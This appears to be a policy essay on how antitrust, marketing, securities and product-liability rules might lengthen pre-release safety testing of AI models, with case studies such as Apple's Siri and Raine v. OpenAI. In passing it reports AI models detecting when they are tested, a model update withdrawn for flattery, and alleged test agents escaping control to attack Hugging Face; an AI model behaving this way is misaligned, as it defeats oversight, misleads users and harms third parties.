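An agreement between AI developers to allow time for safety testing might break antitrust law even if their intentions are good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. AI developers who told a court that competition makes models dangerous would be making a similar argument, although an agreement covering only a short period of testing would do less harm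 to competition than a permanent ban on bidding.

Courts also have reason to be suspicious of companies that agree to delay something. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest US carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. The companies settled, and Senator John Tunney later complained, according to Sporkin, that the settlement didn't make them undo the damage. AI developers could cause similar harm if, for example, they all agreed to delay a safeguard that one of them could have introduced immediately.

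Developers take less antitrust risk by agreeing on which tests to run than by agreeing on dates. They could adopt a common standard for what to test before release, while each decided when to start testing and when to launch. A company that tested more efficiently could still release first. Competitors have long written safety standards together. The National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many US states and cities have adopted as law, had more than 31,500 members when the Supreme Court considered its procedures in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). Stucke explains that such an association can reduce its antitrust risk by relying on objective expert judgement and preventing members with a financial interest from biasing the result. For AI, that would probably mean giving outside experts real influence over the standard, because one written only by the largest developers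 could include tests that smaller competitors can't afford.

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 general guidelines for collaboration between competitors, so developers can no longer rely on them. Developers can still ask either agency about a specific plan. In 1994, the FTC told two medical associations that their programme for reviewing doctors' fees was unlikely to break the law, and that competitors may regulate themselves to protect consumers from fraud and deception. That letter is only mildly encouraging for AI developers, because reviewing fees doesn't keep a product off the market.

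AI developers could also ask Congress to require a minimum testing period for all of them. Companies can generally lobby the government together without breaking antitrust law, even if the result would limit competition. In *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court refused to extend that protection to a company that had lobbied a private standards body.

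## Which disclosure and marketing rules have restrained early claims?

Antitrust law doesn't restrict most early announcements because a violation generally requires a dominant firm and a deliberate lie. Other American rules apply to companies of any size and limit what they can say or sell before a regulator approves their product, what dates they can promise buyers, and what they can tell investors. These rules might make companies' claims more accurate without lengthening their testing, so each effect needs separate evidence.

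### Drugs and medical devices

While a drug is still in trials, the regulation 21 CFR 312.7 bars the company, its researchers and anyone acting for them from claiming "in a promotional context" that the drug is safe or effective for the use they are studying. The regulation, as quoted by Eye on FDA, also protects the exchange of scientific information, including in the popular press.

The ban covers claims that turn out to be true. Even after a successful trial, a company can't advertise a drug as effective before the FDA approves it. But it can tell a medical conference that 60 of 100 patients recovered on the drug, compared with 35 of 100 on a placebo. A press release about the same trial could be allowed or banned, depending on its wording.

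The FDA can enforce the rule with a warning letter, which tells a company to correct the violation but doesn't impose a fine. Mondaq describes a letter to a company whose chief executive at the time had talked up an unapproved drug in a video interview. The company had linked to the interview from its website. So the FDA at least sometimes treats an executive's remarks as promotion. Mondaq adds that such letters aren't typical and that the FDA hadn't sent one for this kind of claim for some time.

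The small number of letters could mean that companies obey the rule or that the FDA seldom looks for violations. Either way, the rule hasn't stopped drug companies from making announcements. *Beware of Vaporware* (Prentice and Langmore, 1994) quotes a 1992 newspaper article about biotechnology companies that had few or no products but "lots of press releases".

Drug trials are long because the FDA requires evidence before it approves a drug, and the limit on promotion doesn't lengthen them. It may reduce the pressure to finish early, since a company that can't advertise a drug has fewer customers waiting for it. But the regulation also limits testing. A company may not "unduly prolong" an investigation once it seems to have enough data to apply for approval, according to FindLaw's *Promotion of investigational drugs*. Presumably this is meant to stop companies from using research as a reason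 to supply an unapproved drug for years.

The rule for medical devices, 21 CFR 812.7, is similar but also limits prices. According to the text reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Prohibition of promotion and other practices*, a company may charge trial participants and researchers only enough to recover its costs. AI developers have no such limit and can charge full price for a "preview" of a model they are still testing.

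A price cap on previews would make it less profitable to sell an unfinished model. It would also make each day before the full release more expensive for the developer, giving it more reason to hurry. This pressure matters less for medical devices because the FDA decides when the company has enough evidence. An AI developer that could end its own preview at any time might end it sooner.

### Radio equipment

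The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires authorisation for phones, routers and other devices that emit radio waves, partly to stop them from interfering with each other. Depending on the device, either an outside body certifies it or the supplier declares that it complies, and both procedures require tests.

47 CFR 2.803 generally forbids companies to market a radio-frequency device until it is authorised. eCFR's *Marketing of Radio-frequency Devices* defines marketing to include advertising a device for sale and shipping it to shops. A company may show an unauthorised device at a trade show, but only with a notice that it isn't for sale.

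Companies that must file public documents with a regulator may announce a product earlier so that the filing doesn't reveal it first. Apple presented the first iPhone in January 2007 and started selling it that June. Steve Jobs told the audience that Apple had to apply for FCC approval, which would take a few months, and that he preferred to introduce the phone himself rather than let the FCC do it.

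In 2021, the FCC relaxed its rule to let companies make conditional sales to the general public. Companies could already make such sales to retailers and wholesalers. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, had complained that the rules could slow new products. According to the FCC (2021), everyone who commented on its proposal was broadly in favour.

FCC rules now let a company take orders from consumers before a device is authorised. The company must tell them prominently that they will get the device only if it is authorised, and explain any refund policy that applies if it isn't. Devices that need certification can also go to shops early, but only after an accredited laboratory has finished testing them and the company has applied for certification. The shops can't display them, and the company must be able to get them all back. The FCC allowed companies to import up to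 12,000 units of each device for this purpose, after most commenters said its original figure of 4,000 was too low.

A company can't skip the tests even if thousands of paying customers are waiting. This protects better than a minimum number of days would, because the device has to meet a technical standard, however long that takes.

The industry's complaint is fairly good evidence that the old rule prevented some early sales, since companies have little reason to campaign against a rule they can ignore. The FCC also fines offenders, including the online retailer HobbyKing, which it fined nearly $3 million in 2020 for marketing unauthorised drone transmitters. We can't tell from either fact how much longer companies tested their products because of the rule.

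Such a rule would be harder to write for AI because there is no agreed measurement of whether a model is safe enough to release, whereas an engineer can measure a transmitter's power and compare it with a published limit. A developer could still copy the conditional sale without a law. For example, it could take orders for delivery on 1 March, say that the date depends on the results of named safety tests, and offer refunds if the model fails them.

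### Cars and the Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act prohibits manufacturers from selling or offering to sell a new car in the United States unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has certified that it meets emissions standards. The EPA can seek a penalty for every car sold without a valid certificate, so a large manufacturer that ignored the rule could owe billions of dollars.

The law regulates the sale of a car much more tightly than its announcement, so carmakers can still talk about future models. Tesla began taking refundable $1,000 deposits for its Model 3 in March 2016, more than a year before the first customers got their cars.

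Volkswagen's diesel scandal is good evidence of how much power a regulator has when it can withhold a certificate. Researchers found in 2014 that some of the company's diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. For over a year, Volkswagen gave the authorities various explanations. It admitted using software to cheat on the tests only after the EPA and California's regulator made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation.

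Volkswagen sold nearly half a million certified cars in the United States with software that recognised when a car was being tested and reduced its emissions. A legal requirement to test before sale guarantees that the tests take place, but it is much less useful if the product behaves differently during them. AI developers have a similar problem with models that can detect when they are being tested, although the company may not intend the deception.

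### Promised shipping dates

Of existing rules, the FTC's rule on mail, internet and telephone orders (16 CFR 435) is the closest to a law on release dates. It dates from 1975 and requires a seller that advertises a shipping date to have a "reasonable basis" for that date when advertising it. It doesn't require approval before a sale.

The FTC explains in its guide for businesses that a reasonable basis means enough information to satisfy a "reasonable and prudent businessperson" acting in good faith. The seller should have considered how many people will order and whether its stock and warehouse can cope. If the seller gives no date, it normally needs a reasonable basis for expecting to ship within 30 days.

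Unlike antitrust law, this rule covers careless promises by sellers of any size. If the FTC sues and the seller can't document the systems it used to ship on time, the court presumes that the seller had no reasonable basis for its promise unless the seller proves otherwise. If a similar rule applied to AI models, a developer without a written testing schedule would face the same presumption when sued over an announced release date.

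A seller that is going to be late must offer buyers a choice between waiting and a full refund. If the first delay is 30 days or less, not replying counts as agreeing to wait. If the first delay is longer or indefinite, or if the seller misses its revised date, not replying generally cancels the order.

This can make a big difference. Suppose a company has sold 10,000 AI-powered headsets for $500 each and has to delay them. Each time it writes to its customers, 5% cancel, 40% agree to wait and 55% ignore the message.

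| Delay | What silence means | Orders lost | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First delay, 20 days | Agreement to wait | 500 | $250,000 |
| First delay, 45 days | Cancellation | 6,000 | $3 million |
| Second delay, after a first delay of 20 days | Cancellation | 5,700 more | $2.85 million more |

Some of these customers would order again, so the lasting loss would be smaller, but the company still has a strong reason to keep its first delay to 30 days and avoid a second. If its testers find a problem that will take 45 days to fix, a manager may be tempted to decide that 30 days is enough. The revised date also needs a reasonable basis, but the company judges that itself, and the FTC would review it only later.

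The rule therefore encourages sellers to promise a later date, which leaves more time for testing. Once a seller has promised a date, however, the rule discourages delays for further testing by raising the cost of missing that date. This cost is limited because the seller can always cancel the orders and refund the money instead of shipping a product that isn't ready.

A company can also avoid the problem by being open about its uncertainty. The FTC once told a publisher that it could advertise a product that was only planned, which the FTC calls "dry-testing", as long as it made clear that the product might never ship and met several other conditions.

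Most AI products fall outside the rule because it covers goods, such as a robot or headset ordered online, but not services, such as a chatbot subscription. The FTC can still use its general powers against deceptive claims about services, but those powers don't automatically give customers a choice between waiting and a refund.

### Did the FTC's fines change what sellers promised?

Online shops competed fiercely on delivery times before Christmas 1999. The FTC later said that many promised to ship orders overnight or within 48 or 72 hours, and that some couldn't. This is a bit like AI developers competing to release the next model, except that a regulator could check whether the shops shipped each order on time.

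In July 2000, the FTC announced settlements with seven sellers, including Macys.com, Toysrus.com and the music shop CDnow. It accused all seven of not giving customers a timely choice between waiting and cancelling, and four of also taking orders without a reasonable basis for their shipping claims. The FTC (2000) alleged in its complaint against Macys.com that the shop kept promising 48-hour shipping after problems with its orders had made that unrealistic.

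The penalties totaled about $1.5 million, and the largest was $350,000, which isn't much for a national retailer. But the companies also had to report within 120 days on how they were complying, so the reports were due around the start of the next Christmas season.

In January 2001, the FTC said it had seen fewer complaints about late deliveries that season and didn't think new investigations were warranted. It said sellers had "toned down shipment claims" and improved their inventory systems and relations with suppliers. By the same point a year earlier, the FTC had begun investigating more than a dozen companies.

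This is the best evidence that enforcing any of these rules changed what companies promised, but the FTC was judging its own campaign and had no comparison group of sellers that weren't subject to the rule. Retailers would also have wanted to avoid another Christmas of angry customers even without the fines. Accenture's *Online Holiday Shopping Improves Dramatically Over Last Year* attributes the improvement to sellers learning from their mistakes.

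Online shopping was still unreliable in the 2000 holiday season. E-Commerce Times' *U.S. Gives Holiday E-tailers Passing Grade* cites Accenture's finding that 67% of orders didn't arrive as ordered and 12% hadn't arrived by Christmas. The same article cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which 79% of shoppers were completely satisfied, so the two firms were presumably measuring quite different things.

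The sellers seem to have responded by promising less and getting better at shipping. An AI developer under a similar rule could do the same, or it could meet its release dates by testing less. Customers who receive a model on time can't easily tell how well the developer tested it, whereas they would notice if a shop hadn't sent their parcel.

### Product forecasts and investors

Companies usually announce products to impress customers, but investors hear the announcements too. If the product then arrives late or doesn't work, the share price may fall, and investors can sue for fraud under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. They have to show, among other things, that the company made a misleading statement deliberately or very recklessly, and that the statement cost them money.

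The best-known early case concerned Apple's Lisa computer, which went on sale in 1983 and flopped. Apple had promoted the Lisa and its new disk drive, Twiggy, in press releases and interviews. In 1989 an appeals court rejected most of the investors' claims about the Lisa because the press had already reported the risks, but it allowed claims about Twiggy to go to trial. Apple had told the public that the drive had gone through extensive testing, although internal tests had recently found it slow and unreliable.

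On 30 May 1991, a jury found that Apple's promotion had misled investors. According to Prentice and Langmore, the verdict would have led to more than $100 million in damages. The trial judge set the verdict aside because the jury had contradicted itself by finding two Apple employees liable but clearing Apple, which was legally responsible for what they did in their jobs. The case later settled for $16 million, more than half of which went to the investors' lawyers.

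The judge's reason was unrelated to whether Apple's claims were acceptable. Prentice and Langmore warned that another jury could return an equally large verdict on similar facts. The most relevant detail for AI developers is that the claim about Twiggy's testing went to trial. A company can be honestly mistaken about a release date, but it knows whether it has tested its product and what the tests found. As under antitrust law, though, a developer can avoid the risk by saying nothing about its tests.

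The threat of lawsuits hadn't stopped vaporware by 1994. Prentice and Langmore report that at a single trade show in 1990, more than 130 companies announced notebook computers ahead of launch, and fewer than 50 delivered one. They also describe an attempt at self-regulation, in which a committee of the software industry's trade association recommended that companies not announce a product until beta testing had begun. Even so, they conclude that vaporware was still endemic.

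In 1995, Congress made it harder to sue companies over forecasts by passing the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. Its "safe harbour" covers forward-looking statements, including a company's plans for its products. A company is protected if it identifies a statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, investors lose unless they prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false.

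The statement "We expect to release the model in June" can be legally protected because it concerns future plans, unlike "The model has passed its safety tests," which is a claim about the present. A similar distinction helped Tesla in 2024, when a federal judge dismissed investors' complaint about its self-driving technology, partly because some of the statements concerned future plans.

The safe harbour may be quite useful for safety testing. If a developer warns investors that safety tests might delay its next model, it is better protected when they do. The warning takes almost no effort and makes it easier to release the model late. But it must be honest, because courts have held that a company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has.

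Without such a warning, securities law can encourage a company to rush. Investors normally sue after the share price falls, and announcing a delay can easily make it fall. Releasing a badly tested product on time may not affect the share price until something goes wrong.

### Companies that are about to list their shares

The safe harbour doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, or companies that don't yet have to publish regular financial reports, which include most private AI developers. Private developers can also be sued for fraud if they mislead the funds that invest in them.

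The rules for the prospectus are stricter still, because investors who sue over a misleading statement in a company's registration documents don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. An older doctrine developed by the courts gives some protection to forecasts that carry specific warnings. Even so, a company preparing to list has a strong reason to leave out a release date that it might miss and to describe everything that could delay its products. Anthropic's warning that safety work could slow it down is to be expected under these rules, so it is weak evidence of the company's attitude to safety.

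Now that Anthropic has listed its shares, it can use the safe harbour for new forecasts, which makes discussing future models somewhat safer than it was during the offering. But it now also has public shareholders who can sue if a delay lowers the share price.

The Securities Act of 1933 also limits publicity before a share offering. A company can't offer shares to the public until it files its registration documents, and regulators may treat publicity that excites investors as an offer. If the company breaks this rule, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may delay the offering, and people who bought shares may be able to demand their money back.

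These limits led the software company Salesforce to postpone its offering in 2004 after a newspaper profiled its chief executive. They also led Google to add the text of a Playboy interview with its founders to its prospectus, because the interview appeared shortly before its offering the same year.

A company can continue its normal advertising during this period and keep giving customers the kind of factual information it usually does. The exemption for companies that aren't yet public doesn't cover forecasts, so the head of an AI developer would be taking a risk by making claims about next year's model. Fewer such claims might mean fewer public deadlines for testers. But the effect lasts only a few months, and a company about to sell shares may also be very keen to release an impressive new model.

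### Siri

Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a class action over its delayed upgrade to Siri, its voice assistant. In June 2024 Apple demonstrated a version that could use personal information and control apps. It advertised these features when it launched the iPhone 16 that September, although they weren't available yet. According to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action Over Delayed Siri* (2026), the ads ran for several months before Apple delayed the features in March 2025 and withdrew the ads.

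Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI* reports that Peter Landsheft filed the first customer lawsuit that month and that seven related ones followed. The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026) explains that the customers argued the advertising had led them to pay too much for their phones. They didn't have to show that the missing features had harmed them in any other way.

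Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle claims over delayed Siri features, without admitting wrongdoing. A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in July 2026, and the final hearing is due on 29 September 2027 (9to5Mac, *Apple’s $250 million Siri settlement just got approved, here’s who gets paid*). Customers have until 21 December 2026 to make a claim (AppleInsider, *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features*, 2026).

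Customers expect to receive about $25 per phone, and at most $95. The Next Web's *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m* reports roughly 36 million eligible devices. If customers claimed for all of them, the settlement would pay less than $7 per device before legal fees. It can pay $25 per device only if customers claim for at most 28% of them.

In a separate case, *Tucker v. Apple*, investors accuse the company of securities fraud. In February 2026, Apple asked the court to dismiss the case. Apple said there was no proof that it knew in June 2024 that the features would take longer than expected, according to Channel Africa's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction*. Both sides had finished their written arguments on the request by August 2026, according to Kessler Topaz, a law firm representing investors.

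If Apple's account is right, it made an honest mistake about the date. That is a good defence against investors, who have to prove that Apple knew the date was wrong or was very reckless. It is a weaker defence against customers, who can win under California's consumer laws if the advertising was likely to mislead them, whatever Apple believed.

The $250 million settlement is large compared with the FTC's fines in 2000, but small for Apple, whose revenue in its 2025 financial year was about $416 billion, or roughly $250 million every five hours. That amount alone seems unlikely to stop a company of Apple's size from advertising a feature early, though it might worry a smaller one.

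Apple chose to miss its date, saying that the features needed more time to meet its quality standards. Months of advertising to millions of people who had already bought the phone didn't force Apple to release the features on time. However, quality isn't the same as safety, and Apple was in an unusually comfortable position because it had already sold the phones and they worked without the new Siri. A developer whose only product is the model it has advertised would lose much more by waiting.

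The lawsuits against Apple arose because it advertised features early and delivered them late. Apple could have avoided them by waiting to advertise. Once the ads had run, though, it might have reduced its legal risk by releasing a poor version on time, since the customers' main complaint was that the features didn't exist.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | What it restricts | Enforcement | Evidence that it changed behaviour | Effect on testing |
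|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs (21 CFR 312.7) | Promoting a drug as safe or effective before approval | Occasional FDA warning letters | Weak; companies still publicise trials heavily | Little by itself; the approval requirement makes companies test |
| Medical devices (21 CFR 812.7) | Promotion before approval, and charging more than costs during trials | FDA | None found here | Little by itself, as with drugs |
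| Radio devices (47 CFR 2.803) | Delivery to users before authorisation; since 2021, consumers can order earlier | FCC fines | Fairly good; the industry campaigned to relax it | Companies must finish the required tests |
| Cars (Clean Air Act) | Sale without an emissions certificate | EPA penalties and refusal of certificates | Strong; it forced Volkswagen to confess | Companies must pass the tests, but can cheat |
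| Shipping dates (16 CFR 435) | Promising a date without a reasonable basis | FTC penalties, and refunds for buyers | Moderate; sellers promised less after the 2000 cases | More time if the seller picks a later date, but more pressure once it has promised |
| Consumer law on advertising (Siri) | Misleading buyers about what a product will do | Lawsuits by customers | Apple withdrew its ads, but before any court ruling | Unclear; it can reward releasing something on time |
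| Securities fraud law | Misleading investors about a product | Lawsuits by investors, and the SEC | Weak; vaporware was still common after the Lisa verdict | Discourages false claims about testing, but can make delays costly |
| Publicity before a share offering | Exciting investors before the company has registered its shares | Delayed offerings and refunds for investors | Good, but only for a few months | Probably small |

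## Does liability for harm make firms test longer?

Liability law makes a company pay when its product harms people, even if it promised them nothing, whereas advertising and securities rules mostly punish a company for what it says about a product. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to keep testing past an announced release date. How strong that reason is depends on what injured people have to prove in court.

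### How a short test schedule becomes evidence

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. American judges often use a test from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, under which a firm should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent. If two more weeks of testing would cost $10 million and prevent an expected $15 million of injuries, a firm that skipped them would be negligent under this test. If the firm had planned those weeks and then dropped them to meet a launch date, the old schedule would be good evidence against it, though the firm could reply that it did the same work faster.

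A firm is usually strictly liable for a design defect, so it can owe damages however careful it was. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* in *Raine v. OpenAI* sets out California's two tests. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Neither test depends on how long the firm spent on safety testing, so a short schedule helps the plaintiff only indirectly, for example as evidence that engineers knew of a safer design but had no time to build it.

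A firm can be liable for failing to warn about dangers it knew about or, in California, could have known about given the science of the time. Running out of time to test doesn't excuse the firm if a known test would have revealed the danger.

Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish the defendant. To win them in California, a plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, a senior person must have taken part in the conduct or approved it. Whether a developer owes punitive damages can therefore depend heavily on who shortened the tests and what the testers had told them.

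*Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981) concerned the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. The appeals court called the Pinto "a rush project" in which styling had come before engineering. But the worst evidence against Ford was that it had seen the problem in crash tests of prototypes and sold the car without fairly cheap repairs. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

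### Would more testing have prevented the injury?

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the firm tested too little and that proper testing would probably have prevented the injury. For an AI model, the second requirement means showing that the missing tests would have covered the relevant behaviour, that they would have revealed the problem, that the company would then have fixed it or delayed the release, and that the fix or delay would have prevented this person's injury. If a jury thought each of these four steps 80% likely, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be only 41%.

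The usual standard of proof in civil cases is "more likely than not", which lets firms avoid liability for small cuts to testing. Take the earlier model, in which each day of testing removes about 5% of the remaining risk, and suppose a full schedule would have led to 100 injuries. Cutting seven days raises the number to about 142. Each victim has a 30% chance of being among the extra 42, so without more specific evidence they all lose. Cutting 20 days raises the number to about 272, and each victim has a 63% chance of being among the extra 172. They could all win, including the 100 who would have been injured anyway.

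A chat log can sometimes provide better evidence than these averages by showing exactly how the model failed. A plaintiff who sues for a design defect can skip most of the argument about testing, because they have to prove that the defect, rather than the short schedule, caused the injury. Strict liability therefore gives a firm a reason to release a safer product, but the firm will test longer only if it expects testing to make the product safer.

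### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They claim design defects, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, and they want punitive damages.

The Raines allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, and that Altman moved the launch up to 13 May to get ahead of Google's event on 14 May. They say OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. They also quote William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, who described safety work done to meet the shipping date as "rushed and not very solid".

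These are allegations, and the one about the single week is based on press reports. If the case reaches the stage where each side must hand over documents, the family could obtain the original test schedule, which no journalist has published.

The Raines' most useful evidence comes from the GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, which gave two sets of scores for GPT-4o. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o got a perfect score when testers asked one harmful question at a time, but only 73.5% in longer conversations. The Raines infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions before its launch, although people often talk to ChatGPT for hours.

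If that is right, OpenAI missed something important and measurable, but the launch date was not necessarily to blame. Computers can run long conversations overnight, so a team might have managed this test within the week if it had thought of it. Without that idea, it might have missed the problem even with six months of testing.

The Raines' other allegations also weaken the link between the schedule and Adam's death. They say that five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced a rule that ChatGPT must refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation, and that in February 2025 it removed self-harm from its list of prohibited topics. OpenAI's explanation is that safeguards weaken in long conversations, which the family calls a distraction from this deliberate change. But if OpenAI chose this behaviour, more testing would have helped only if the results had persuaded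 OpenAI to reverse that choice. The February change also came nine months after the launch, so no test in May 2024 could have covered it. The family's partial answer is that the rushed launch left OpenAI too little time to find contradictions in its new rules.

OpenAI denied in its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said he had been at risk for years, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, responded that OpenAI had ignored evidence that it rushed GPT-4o to market. OpenAI has separately denied cutting corners on the launch.

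### The later lawsuits over GPT-4o

Other families have made the same claim about the launch. In Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, the mother of Alice Carrier, who died in July 2025, alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into one week. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the allegation almost word for word. The additional lawsuits add little evidence because the lawyers are drawing on the same few reports.

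In the Carrier case, it is hard to blame the tests before launch. Alice's mother says ChatGPT responded appropriately to her daughter throughout 2024, including the months after GPT-4o became Alice's default model. The complaint blames later updates, one of which OpenAI withdrew within about a week in April 2025 because it made the model too agreeable. Longer testing of those updates might have helped, but another month of testing before the original launch probably wouldn't have, unless it had led OpenAI to design the model differently.

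Courts have mostly decided procedural questions. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on traditional product liability theories, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to end a separate suit by the family of a man who killed his mother and himself. That ruling lets the case continue but doesn't establish that the family's claims are true.

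When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* on 1 December 2026, the families did not yet know whether OpenAI could be held liable. There is no known verdict on whether a week of testing was too short.

One earlier ruling suggests that such claims can at least get past the first stage of a lawsuit. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the maker of a chatbot app over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The defendants settled before trial, so the case doesn't show what proof a jury would have required.

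### Do the state lawsuits make the same claim?

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company moved the GPT-4o launch ahead of Google's and did "a one-week evaluation" instead of months of testing, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. The state's ten counts include two for negligence and two for product liability, The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports.

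Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states accuse the company more broadly of rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing. Bernard and Hendrix don't mention the GPT-4o week in their summary, though the complaints are long and may refer to it. The eight states also share lawyers, and their complaints contain large identical passages, so they are in effect making the same argument in each court.

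| Lawsuit | Main allegation about testing | One week for GPT-4o? |
|---|---|---|
| Raine | Launch date cut testing; tests ignored long conversations | Yes |
| Carrier | Launch date cut testing; later updates made the model worse | Yes |
| Florida | Launch date cut testing | Yes |
| Eight states | Too little testing between releases, and misleading claims about it | Not in published summaries |
| California | Dangerous tests in an insecure environment | The case concerns a 2026 cyberattack |

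The eight states rely mainly on consumer-protection law, alleging that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). A state can often win such a case by showing that a company's statements were likely to deceive people, without proving that longer testing would have prevented harm. OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

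Penalties for misleading claims might only make developers say less about their testing, but court orders could affect testing more directly. Some of the states suing OpenAI want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the developer can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). If a court agreed, OpenAI would need to produce that evidence before continuing, regardless of any date it had announced.

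California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over harm that happened during testing. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment, from which they attacked Hugging Face. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. If the state wins, developers will have a reason to test more securely. They might run fewer dangerous tests or take longer to prepare them.

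### Has liability changed how firms develop products?

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared product research spending and new product launches among American manufacturers with different liability costs, which they measured with insurance data. Higher liability costs were associated with more product research at low and moderate cost levels and with less at very high levels. At the average level in their sample, liability raised the ratio of research spending to sales by about 15%.

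The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes. Viscusi and Moore think this fits the growing importance of design-defect claims, since a firm worried about such claims would work on its designs. Firms may have spent some of the extra money on safety tests, but they could also have spent it on products unrelated to safety, and the data don't separate the two.

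In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Galasso and Luo studied a sudden rise in liability risk. Around 1990, jaw implants made by a small company called Vitek began to fail, and Vitek went bankrupt. Patients then sued the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants soon followed, and large suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants.

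Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices, before and after 1990. Implant patents fell by about 34% relative to the others, while the suppliers' own patenting on these materials didn't change significantly. Other medical devices are a reasonable comparison group because they faced many of the same market conditions, but their suppliers didn't have the same fear. We can't tell from the fall in patents whether the lost implants would have been safe, or whether firms tested the remaining ones for longer.

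The main lesson of the implant case for AI is that victims who can't collect from a small company that builds an app may sue the developer of the underlying model. The developer might respond by testing better, or it might stop selling to small companies in risky fields such as medicine.

Another Galasso and Luo study, *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), found that after news reports in late 2009 that CT scanners had given patients too much radiation, firms produced more patents and new products that reduced radiation risk. This suggests that bad news can steer research towards safety, but the study examined a change in how people perceived the risk, not a change in the law.

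A 1994 law ended manufacturers' liability for most small aircraft once they were 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that an aircraft became less likely to crash after this liability ended, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. However, the manufacturers had designed these aircraft decades earlier, so the result is of little use for judging how liability affects testing before a launch. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) reviewed the wider research and found little evidence that liability had made widely sold products safer.

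| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Viscusi and Moore | Innovation | More research at moderate liability costs, less at very high ones |
| Galasso and Luo, implants | Innovation | About 34% fewer implant patents, relative to other devices |
| Galasso and Luo, scanners | Innovation aimed at safety | More risk-reducing patents and products |
| Helland and Tabarrok | Accidents | Fewer after manufacturers' liability ended |

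None of these studies measured testing time. They make it plausible that liability changes what firms work on, but any estimate of how much testing time it would add at an AI developer would be a guess.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so no court has applied it yet. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a commercial activity.

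Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people can be expected to use the product, the needs of its intended users, and its ability to keep learning after release. A product doesn't become defective just because a better one comes out later.

Liability is strict, so a victim doesn't have to show that the firm tested carelessly. The firm can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. How much time the firm had to look for the defect doesn't matter, so a developer that skipped a well-known test to meet its launch date can't use this defense for a defect the test would have revealed. A developer that keeps control of a model after release also has to keep up with new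 knowledge and provide necessary safety updates.

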